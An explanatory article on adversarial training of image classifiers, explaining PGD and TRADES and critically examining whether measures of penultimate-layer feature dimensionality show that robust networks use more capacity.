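# Does adversarial training use up more network capacity? Feature dimensionality and the claim of Madry et al.

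## Background: adversarial training, features and three meanings of capacity

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. It seems to need large networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form and found that small networks could fail at it while larger ones did better. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, reported that the internal features of an adversarially trained network took 143 principal components (directions of greatest variation) to describe, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. This appears to show how the extra capacity is used. Whether the two findings are related depends on what "capacity" means in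 each.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise does far less harm. One of their small networks misclassified every handwritten digit after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but they were still classified correctly about half the time.

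*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how such small changes to an input can have a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum of its *n* inputs. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the shifts add up and the score moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, has *n* = 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 the score moves by about 96*m*. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size would typically move the score by less than 2*m*.

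The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is meaningful only with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Most of the work on CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 of the range allows each value to change by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This is about 3% of the range in either direction, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

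Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack has to be stated because a weak one makes the network look more robust than it is. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 85.04%, and its robust accuracy was 56.96% under a one-step attack, 49.12% under a 20-step attack and 44.28% under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. AutoAttack is the usual test of robustness. The public benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) adopted it because it had exposed overestimates of robustness in almost all earlier evaluations.

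For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 93.02% for a ResNet-18 with standard training, which uses only unmodified images. Its robust accuracy is effectively zero. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a multi-step attack can reduce a standard network's accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training thus lowers this network's clean accuracy by about eight points and raises its robust accuracy by about 44 points. Across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at this budget, clean accuracy averaged 87.49% and robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. The most robust model, a much larger network, reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

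### The min-max objective and one training step

Standard training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss *L* on examples *x* with labels *y*. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss is low for every allowed change, no attack within the budget can succeed.

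Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so the method approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD), repeating the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to change each of the 3,072 values to increase the loss. Each value moves by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it.

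In the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, each training step uses a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2, in units of 1/255. The procedure draws a batch of images and moves each one to a random point within its budget. If this moves a red value from 120 to 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first five attack steps raise the value to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 128, where it stays after the seventh. The procedure then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed image, still paired with its correct label, and updates the weights with an ordinary descent step. It builds new perturbations for the next batch because the weights have changed. The clean image only marks the centre of the allowed region and is not used directly in the weight update.

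Updating the weights on adversarial examples does not obviously reduce the min-max objective, since the perturbations depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for continuously differentiable functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. Adversarial training takes more computing time because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, but this is separate from capacity in any of the senses below.

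### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used variant of adversarial training. It splits the errors under attack into two kinds. Either the network gets the clean example wrong, or it gets it right but the example lies within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push it across. Reducing one kind can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean examples but fails on every example under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases.

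TRADES therefore gives each part its own term in the loss. In the form that Su and colleagues use, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the vector of class probabilities for the clean image, *x*′ is the perturbed image, and *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The weight β is often 6.

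TRADES differs from adversarial training in its target for the perturbed image. Adversarial training compares the network's output for that image with the label, whereas TRADES compares it with the output for the clean image and uses the label only for the clean image. Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a cat a 70% probability of being a cat. Adversarial training pushes the probability for the perturbed picture towards 100%, but the TRADES penalty is already zero if that picture also gets 70%. The PGD attack also changes, and now increases the divergence between the two outputs. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because at the clean image itself the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. The weight update then uses both images.

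The weight on the penalty also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. At common settings, TRADES and adversarial training reach similar accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues trained with TRADES reached 84.02% clean accuracy and 46.98% under AutoAttack. The features can still differ. Su and colleagues found that the two methods produce clearly different feature arrangements in the last layer, so we can't assume that a measurement on a TRADES network also holds for an adversarially trained one.

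### Penultimate-layer features

A ResNet-18 passes the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image through a long series of convolutional layers and ends with a vector *h* of 512 numbers. These are the penultimate-layer features. One linear layer remains. It holds a weight vector *w*<sub>c</sub> and a bias *b*<sub>c</sub> for each of the ten classes, and computes the score

$$z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities. The final layer has only 5,130 of the network's about 11.17 million parameters, so nearly all the parameters are used to compute *h*.

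At most nine of the 512 directions in *h* can affect the output probabilities. The ten scores stay the same if *h* changes at right angles to all ten weight vectors, so at most ten directions affect them. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which removes one more. The features can vary along the other 503 or more directions without changing the output.

Researchers who measure how much of this space a network fills usually count directions rather than individual units. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason for this when they compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images that lay furthest along a random direction in feature space. The images within each set shared equally recognisable themes, so they suggested that the space as a whole carries the information. Researchers therefore usually compute *h* for many images and measure how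 many directions the resulting points spread over.

### Three meanings of capacity

The plainest meaning is **network size**: width, depth or the number of parameters. The designer fixes it before training. Two common choices in this field are ResNet-18, with 11.17 million parameters, and WideResNet-34-10, with 46.16 million. In the first practical work on adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues used a network with 240 units per layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training lowered its error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they increased the width to 1,600 units per layer, the error was 1.14% with standard training and averaged 0.78% with adversarial training. They also changed the rule for when to stop training, so the improvement is not due to size alone.

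**Expressive power** is the set of functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls this representational capacity. A traditional measure, discussed in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. Adding units usually raises expressive power, but the type of architecture also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model, however many inputs it has, cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can do both, because it can approximate any function.

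Training may still fail to find such a function. Arpit and colleagues therefore define "effective capacity" as the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. That set is large in practice, since several successful architectures can memorise their training data outright, according to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Effective capacity describes a training procedure and does not measure how much capacity any one trained network relies on.

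**Capacity in use** is the part of its available degrees of freedom that a particular trained network depends on. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between expressive capacity and "effective model complexity". Hu's slides, *Effective Complexity of Deep Learning Models*, compare a model to a container with a certain capacity, and relate effective complexity to the function that the model represents with its specific parameters. Effective complexity can be far lower than expressive capacity. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) gives the example of a huge network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If every unit stays in its linear range for every valid input, the whole network is no more complex than a linear model.

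Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much capacity a network uses, and the choice of measure can reverse the answer to whether adversarial training uses more. Arpit and colleagues estimated the complexity of what a network had learned by the share of data points near which its prediction changes. They found a higher share in networks trained on random noise than in those trained on real images. By this measure, an adversarially trained network should count as simpler than a standard one, since its training removes these nearby changes. Counting the directions that its features occupy suggests instead that it uses more capacity.

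### From feature dimensions to capacity

The features of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 spread over more of the 512 available directions than those of a standard one. Ramesh and colleagues infer that the robust model "consumes more of its available parameter space". Here capacity means the capacity in use. They call this consistent with the claim by Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training requires adequate network capacity, where capacity means network size. The argument linking the two claims is that more feature dimensions mean more capacity used, and more capacity used means more capacity needed. The first step holds only if the spread of the 512 features reflects how much the network relies on its 11 million parameters. The second requires that a network with less capacity could not have become equally robust in some other way.

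## Measuring how many dimensions a layer's features occupy

The figures 12 and 143 come from one way of counting directions, and other common measures of dimension can give very different numbers for the same features. The component count, participation ratio and effective rank depend on how the features' variance is divided among perpendicular directions, while the intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between neighbouring points.

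### From a feature matrix to a component count

The measurement starts with *N* images. The network computes 512 penultimate-layer features for each one, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix with *N* rows and 512 columns. Subtracting each column's mean moves the cloud of points so that its centre lies at the origin. If *X* is this centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}X^{\top}X$$

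The covariance matrix is 512 by 512. Its diagonal contains the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of *C*, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, λ<sub>1</sub> ≥ λ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ λ<sub>512</sub>. The eigenvalues together make up the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance. The component count κ at a threshold α is the smallest number of components that explain at least that share of the total:

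$$\kappa_\alpha=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{512}\lambda_i}\ge\alpha\Big\}$$

If the only nonzero eigenvalues were 6, 3 and 1, the first two components would explain 90% of the variance, so κ would be 2 at a threshold of 90% and 3 at 95%.

Ramesh and colleagues use a variance cutoff of 95%. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* lists 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% as typical choices, and the method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Neuroscientists use the same count on recordings of brain activity, and *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* found that a variance cutoff was the least accurate of the methods it compared. The most accurate linear method was parallel analysis, which keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than uncorrelated data would produce.

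### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals *D*. For the eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, it is 100/46, or about 2.2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. They also cite earlier work in which taking as many top components as the participation ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* found that the ratio correlates well with the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance.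 The participation ratio will therefore usually be lower than κ at 95%.

Effective rank uses entropy. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives shares *p*<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1, like probabilities, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

For singular values of 6, 3 and 1, the effective rank is about 2.5. Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They wanted a continuous version of rank because gradient methods cannot minimise a quantity that takes only whole-number values. They proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Scaling the matrix or rotating the axes does not change it. If two variables are so strongly correlated that one direction holds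 99% of their variance, their covariance matrix has rank 2 but an effective rank of about 1.06.

Both measures convert an uneven spectrum into an equivalent number of equal eigenvalues, which is how Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality. (Some papers also use the term for a quantity computed from the Hessian, the curvature of the loss as the weights change, which does not measure the spread of features.) *Exploring neural manifolds* treats the two measures as roughly equal in typical cases. For the same eigenvalues, effective rank is always at least as large as the other measure, and it can be much larger when many small eigenvalues follow a few large ones. This is because the other measure squares each eigenvalue's share of the total, which nearly removes the small shares, while the logarithm in effective rank's entropy leaves them some weight.

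Effective rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. Roy and Vetterli defined it on singular values, which for a covariance matrix are the same as the eigenvalues. The singular values of the centred feature matrix *X* are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so using *X* gives the small ones much more weight. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method that enlarges a network during adversarial training, uses the feature matrix, so its values cannot be compared with effective ranks computed from a covariance matrix.

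### A worked spectrum

A made-up example shows how far the measures can disagree. Two networks each sort images into ten classes. Ten class centres span at most nine directions, and in both networks the features have a variance of 10 along each of nine class directions, or 90 in all. The other 503 directions form a tail of small, equal eigenvalues, with a total variance of 4 in network A and 10 in network B.

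| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 94 | 100 |
| Share of variance in the tail | 4.3% | 10% |
| κ at 90% | 9 | 9 |
| κ at 95% | 9 | 261 |
| κ at 99% | 394 | 462 |
| Participation ratio | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Effective rank, covariance matrix | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Effective rank, centred feature matrix | 206 | 289 |

In network A, the nine class directions explain 90/94, or 95.7%, of the variance. This meets the 95% threshold without any of the tail, so κ is 9. In network B they explain only 90%, and the other 5 units of variance must come from tail directions that hold 10/503, or about 0.02, each. Reaching the threshold takes 252 of them, so κ is 9 + 252 = 261. Each of these tail directions adds one to κ, the same as a class direction with about 500 times the variance.

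The participation ratio is 94²/900.03 for A and 100²/900.20 for B. Squaring makes the tail's contribution to the denominator negligible, so the ratio changes only because the total variance is 6% larger. Effective rank falls in between. In B, the tail has 10% of the variance spread over 503 directions, which adds 0.1 × ln 503, or about 0.62, to the entropy. In A, it adds 0.26. Part of the remaining difference comes from how the variance is divided between the tail and the class directions.

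κ is most sensitive where the tail is just large enough to exceed the allowance. In this example a tail of 4.7 gives a κ of 9 at 95%, a tail of 5 gives 35 and a tail of 6 gives 110. The values that Ramesh and colleagues reported, 12 and 143, would correspond to tails of 4.76 and 6.58. That is a change from 5.0% to 6.8% of the variance, and the participation ratio would only go from 10.0 to 10.4. Real spectra fall off gradually instead of having a flat tail, which makes κ less jumpy, so this does not explain the measured gap. It does show that a twelvefold difference in κ can come from a small difference in how the variance is spread.

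None of these measures depends on which directions the variance lies in. If the final layer's scores depend only on the nine class directions, the tail can grow from 4 to 10 without changing any output. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) used the features of 32 vision networks to predict activity in the visual cortex. The participation ratio did not correlate well with the prediction error, because the error also depends on how well the eigenvectors line up with the brain responses. This alignment was the main reason trained networks predicted better than untrained ones.

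### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two whether it is flat or rolled up. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

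Call these distances *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and their ratio μ = *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>. The volume of a ball in *d* dimensions grows as the *d*-th power of its radius. In high dimensions, a slightly larger ball therefore has much more room for a second neighbour, and μ tends to be close to 1. If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

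$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln\mu}$$

The density cancels out. Setting *F* to one half gives a median ratio of 2<sup>1/*d*</sup>, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

The method computes μ for every point, sorts the values and takes *F* as each point's rank divided by the number of points. Plotting −ln(1 − *F*) against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest μ, because outliers can distort the fit. Leaving them out changed the estimate for a heavy-tailed, 20-dimensional dataset from 6.05 to 22.16. For a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the estimate was 2.01 with or without them.

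The estimate depends on scale. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. With more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the measurement on smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Sharp edges in the data also cause overestimates. Chun and colleagues add that TwoNN is often highly sensitive to noise and cannot measure how many directions the whole set spreads over.

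The spectrum does not determine the TwoNN estimates for networks A and B. Suppose the variance in the nine class directions comes entirely from differences between class centres. Each image's nearest neighbours are then in its own class, and their distances depend only on the tail. If the tails have the same shape, all these distances are about 1.6 times as large in B as in A, which leaves the ratio *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub> unchanged. TwoNN then gives both networks the same intrinsic dimension, which can be far above nine.

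### Why a linear count can exceed the intrinsic dimension

PCA counts straight directions, so it can give a curved set more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, one angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle varies equally in two directions, so its participation ratio and its κ at 95% are both 2.

Curves in higher dimensions can make the gap arbitrarily large. For example, a point with coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t* and so on up to cos 50*t* and sin 50*t* traces a closed curve through 100 dimensions as *t* goes from 0 to 2π, with equal variance in each dimension. κ at 95% is 95, and the participation ratio and effective rank are both 100, but the intrinsic dimension is one. Similarly, photographs of an object turning on a stand differ only in the angle, but their features may follow a path that bends through many directions.

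In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compared networks whose units respond to few classes with networks whose units respond to many. In each layer, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Because PCA can mislead on curved sets, they repeated the analysis with TwoNN and got qualitatively similar results. The two methods may not agree for standard and adversarially trained networks.

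κ can also be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, because it leaves out directions with little variance that still affect the distances between close neighbours. Only the full count of nonzero eigenvalues is always at least as large as the intrinsic dimension of a smooth set. A high κ therefore shows that the variance is spread over many straight directions, but not how many independent quantities the features encode.

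### Why a UMAP plot is weak evidence

Ramesh and colleagues also support their claim with plots made using UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. For a standard network, the images that were easiest to learn form distinct clusters by class. The clusters are harder to tell apart for a network trained with TRADES, and they take this as a sign that its features are hard to reduce to fewer dimensions.

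How distinct the clusters look in the plot mainly reflects how well the classes separate, not how many dimensions the features occupy. Ten compact balls in a 500-dimensional space can appear as ten neat clusters if they are far enough apart. Two classes mixed along a single line will overlap in the plot even though the data have only one dimension. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, so we should expect some extra overlap between classes whatever the dimension of their features.

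The UMAP plot also has two dimensions however many the features occupy. UMAP tries to preserve neighbourhoods rather than variances, so the size of a cluster does not indicate how much variance it has or how many directions it fills. The plot changes with settings such as the number of neighbours. It can suggest a difference worth measuring, but evidence about dimension has to come from κ or another numerical estimate.

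### What a measurement has to specify

Two dimension figures are comparable only if they come from the same layer, the same measure and, for effective rank, the same matrix. The following choices also matter:

- The threshold. In the worked example, the two networks have the same κ at 90%, differ by a factor of 29 at 95% and differ by only 17% at 99%. Leavitt and Morcos repeated their analysis at 90% and 99% for this reason.
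- Training or test images. A network may fit its training images more tightly than new ones, which reduces the variance within each class and shortens the tail. Leavitt and Morcos used test images.
- Clean or perturbed inputs. Ye and colleagues measure effective rank on adversarial images. Leavitt and Morcos measured the features of clean images, and separately the difference between clean and perturbed features. The second measurement gives the dimension of the change that an attack causes, and in early layers it was markedly higher than that of the clean features.
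- Centring and normalisation. Suppose someone forgets to subtract the mean in the worked example, and the mean vector has length 30 and lies along one of the tail directions. That direction then dominates the spectrum, and κ at 95% is 6 for both networks. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation has the opposite effect and raises the weight of quiet units. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1 have a κ of 1 at 95% before this step and 2 after it.
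- The number of classes. Ten class centres span at most nine directions, but 200 can span 199. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, found participation ratios of about 11 to 28 for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and 75 to 265 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The range within each dataset came from differences in training data and pre-training.
- The number of images. After centring, *N* images give at most *N* − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so a batch of 128 images could never produce a κ of 143. The participation ratio is also too low in small samples. When all units are measured, the approximation by Chun and colleagues implies that 1/PR rises by about 1/*N*. A true value of 100 would appear as 50 with 100 images and as 99 with 10,000. They offer a corrected estimator.
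- Random seeds. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the images can have slightly different tails, and near the threshold this can change κ a great deal. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of their ResNet-18 for each setting, and Liu and colleagues averaged over three. Ramesh and colleagues give one value of κ for each type of training, which leaves the variation between runs unknown.

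## What has been measured in standard and adversarially trained networks

Published results conflict on whether adversarial training spreads a network's features over more directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one study found a twelvefold increase and another found almost no increase. In networks that learn new classes from a few examples, adversarial training reduced the number of directions by about half or more. The studies used different thresholds, images and training settings, which could explain some but not all of the disagreement.

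### The twelvefold gap

Ramesh and colleagues mainly studied which training images to keep. Their method, EasyCore, selects easy images, for which the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is small on average over training. They measured feature dimensionality to support a side claim, that adversarial training "uses more dimensions to learn features". For a ResNet-18 with 512 available directions, κ at 95% was 12 (about 2%) with standard training and 143 (about 28%) with TRADES at a budget of 8/255.

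A count of 12 is close to the nine directions that ten class centres can span. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already reported very few dimensions in ordinary networks. When a network was trained to separate CIFAR-10 images into two classes, its penultimate-layer features had rank 2. The paper links this low rank to a small margin between the features and the decision boundary, which lets a small change in the features flip the prediction. If this is right, we might expect a robust network to have features of higher rank. However, the rank also rose when the experimenters switched to the Adam optimiser or added batch normalisation, and neither is a defence against attacks.

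Ramesh and colleagues leave out several details that affect κ. They do not say whether the images came from the training or the test set, whether they were clean or perturbed, or how many random seeds they used for each value. They also do not name the dataset beside the two values. It is probably CIFAR-10, because the accompanying plots show CIFAR-10 and 12 components fit its ten classes much better than the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. They do not report the accuracy of the two networks, so we don't know how much robustness came with the extra 131 components.

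They show that the average input gradients on CIFAR-100 shift upwards after adversarial training, and take this as further support for their view that the robust network uses more of its parameter space. Fewer images then count as easy, which they connect with the class clusters spreading out. But gradient size does not measure how many directions the features occupy, and a cluster can spread out along directions it already occupied.

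### Little or no gap in the same architecture

Five years earlier, Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, compared standard and robust ResNet-18 networks and found much smaller differences. They counted the components that explain 99% of the variance across the test images of each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the count was 70 for standard training, 75 for adversarial training and 70 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the counts were 376, 440 and 339, in the same order. On MNIST, where they used a narrower ResNet-18 with 64 features, they were 9, 9 and 14.

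Adversarial training raised the count by 7% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100, and left it unchanged on MNIST. TRADES, the defence Ramesh and colleagues used, made no difference on CIFAR-10, lowered the count by 10% on CIFAR-100 and raised it by more than half on MNIST. Both defences still improved robustness on CIFAR-10, although the count changed little there. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% with standard training, 36.14% with adversarial training and 43.48% with TRADES.

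Bashivan and colleagues proposed a defence called adversarial feature desensitization (AFD). It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the features of clean images from those of perturbed ones. The main network learns to classify images while making the two kinds of features indistinguishable. They expected AFD to reduce the number of dimensions, since the features should stop responding to perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the number fell to 12, and 123 of the 512 units were zero for every test image.

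This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness needs many feature dimensions. On CIFAR-10, AFD reached 86–87% clean accuracy and 34–37% under AutoAttack, depending on the version, which is about the same as adversarial training, but it used 12 components instead of 75. The component counts are uncertain because the paper reports no error bars and its table and text disagree. The table lists 9, 12 and 304 components for AFD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the text lists 6, 9 and 76. Both CIFAR-10 figures are still far below the count for adversarial training.

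### Adversarial training with the same or fewer dimensions

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) studied a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they measured what they call the local covariance dimension, the share of directions that captures 99% of the covariance of the activations. In the last hidden layer, the share was 0.5% (10 or 11 directions) for standard training and 0.4% (8 or 9 directions) for a baseline labelled "SGD-wd-da". In the other three layers, the two shares differed by at most one percentage point.

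The "da" baseline is an adversarially trained network. The label probably stands for "data augmentation", which here means replacing half of each training batch with adversarial examples. These examples come from a one-step attack, so this defence is weaker than the PGD version and might change the features less.

The same study also produced a robust network with a very high dimension. Parseval training keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to unit length and at right angles to one another, so that no layer can amplify a perturbation. In this network's last hidden layer, 56% of the directions, or about 1,150, contained 99% of the covariance. This is probably a direct effect of the constraint, since the weight matrices no longer shrink some directions much more than others. The Parseval network was about as robust to one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 as the adversarially trained one, for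 which the corresponding figure was only 0.4% of the directions. Cisse and colleagues describe the wider spread as a better use of the network's capacity.

In *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Duan, Kang and colleagues (2022) found that adding an adversarial loss clearly lowered the dimension of the features. Model-agnostic meta-learning trains a set of starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to new classes. They counted the components that explain 90% of the variance in the features of clean images from miniImageNet, a dataset with 100 classes. With one labelled training example per class (one shot), the count was 80 for ordinary meta-learning and 22 with the adversarial loss. With five shots, it was 157 and 71. The count was lower with the adversarial loss at every setting from one to seven shots, by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.6. They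 state that other ways of estimating the dimension gave the same trends.

Duan and colleagues interpret this as a lower capacity of the clean features and suggest that it explains the loss of clean accuracy. For a four-layer network tested with one shot, the robust method they built on lowered clean accuracy from 45.00% to 37.16%. They then increased the number of training shots from one to two, which raises the robust method's dimension count from 22 to 41. Clean accuracy rose to 41.68%, while accuracy under a PGD attack stayed at about 28%. In ordinary meta-learning, extra training shots also raised the dimension count, but one-shot accuracy fell.

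Ramesh and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both treat the change in dimension count as a drawback of robustness, but the count rose in the first study and fell in the second. The difference in tasks may explain this. A CIFAR-10 classifier only has to separate ten known classes, so standard training can gather its features around ten points. A meta-learned network has to handle classes it has never seen, and under standard training its features already spread over 80 or more directions.

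### How many components the classifier uses

κ counts every direction that contributes enough variance, whether or not the final layer uses it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a test that depends on accuracy instead. They kept only the part of the features that lies along the top *K* principal components, passed it to the final layer and increased *K* until the network recovered 99% of its original clean accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss needed 14 components. They did not run the test on a standard network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training raised the number.

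They also found that robust accuracy was highest with 9 components and fell when more were added. They suggest that the perturbations may disproportionately exploit the less important components. If so, the smaller components in a robust network can help the attacker more than they help the classifier. Alternatively, if the attack targeted the full network, removing some components could have blocked that attack without making the smaller network robust to one designed for it.

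Huang and colleagues tested two ways of improving adversarial training with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Training the classifier's features to resemble those of the diffusion model increased the number of components needed from 14 to 42, while adding images generated by the diffusion model reduced it to 11. Aligning the features raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% with a million generated images and no alignment. Both changes improved robustness, so robust accuracy can rise whether the classifier relies on more components or fewer.

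They did compare standard and adversarial training on uniformity, which measures how evenly the feature vectors cover a sphere after each is scaled to length one. Adversarial training lowered uniformity, which they describe as a loss of feature diversity. Lower uniformity is compatible with a higher κ, because uniformity depends on the distances between pairs of feature vectors. Ten tight, widely separated clusters can be more uniform than ten broad clusters that lie closer together, even though the broad clusters fill more directions.

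*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a different count, the number of individual patterns, or "features", that a network represents. This number can exceed the network's number of dimensions if the patterns' directions overlap. Adversarially trained models represented fewer patterns than standard ones. In a synthetic dataset where the experimenters chose which patterns would survive a perturbation, the adversarially trained models dropped exactly the patterns that would not. Representing fewer patterns is compatible with a higher κ, since a few patterns can vary strongly along many separate directions.

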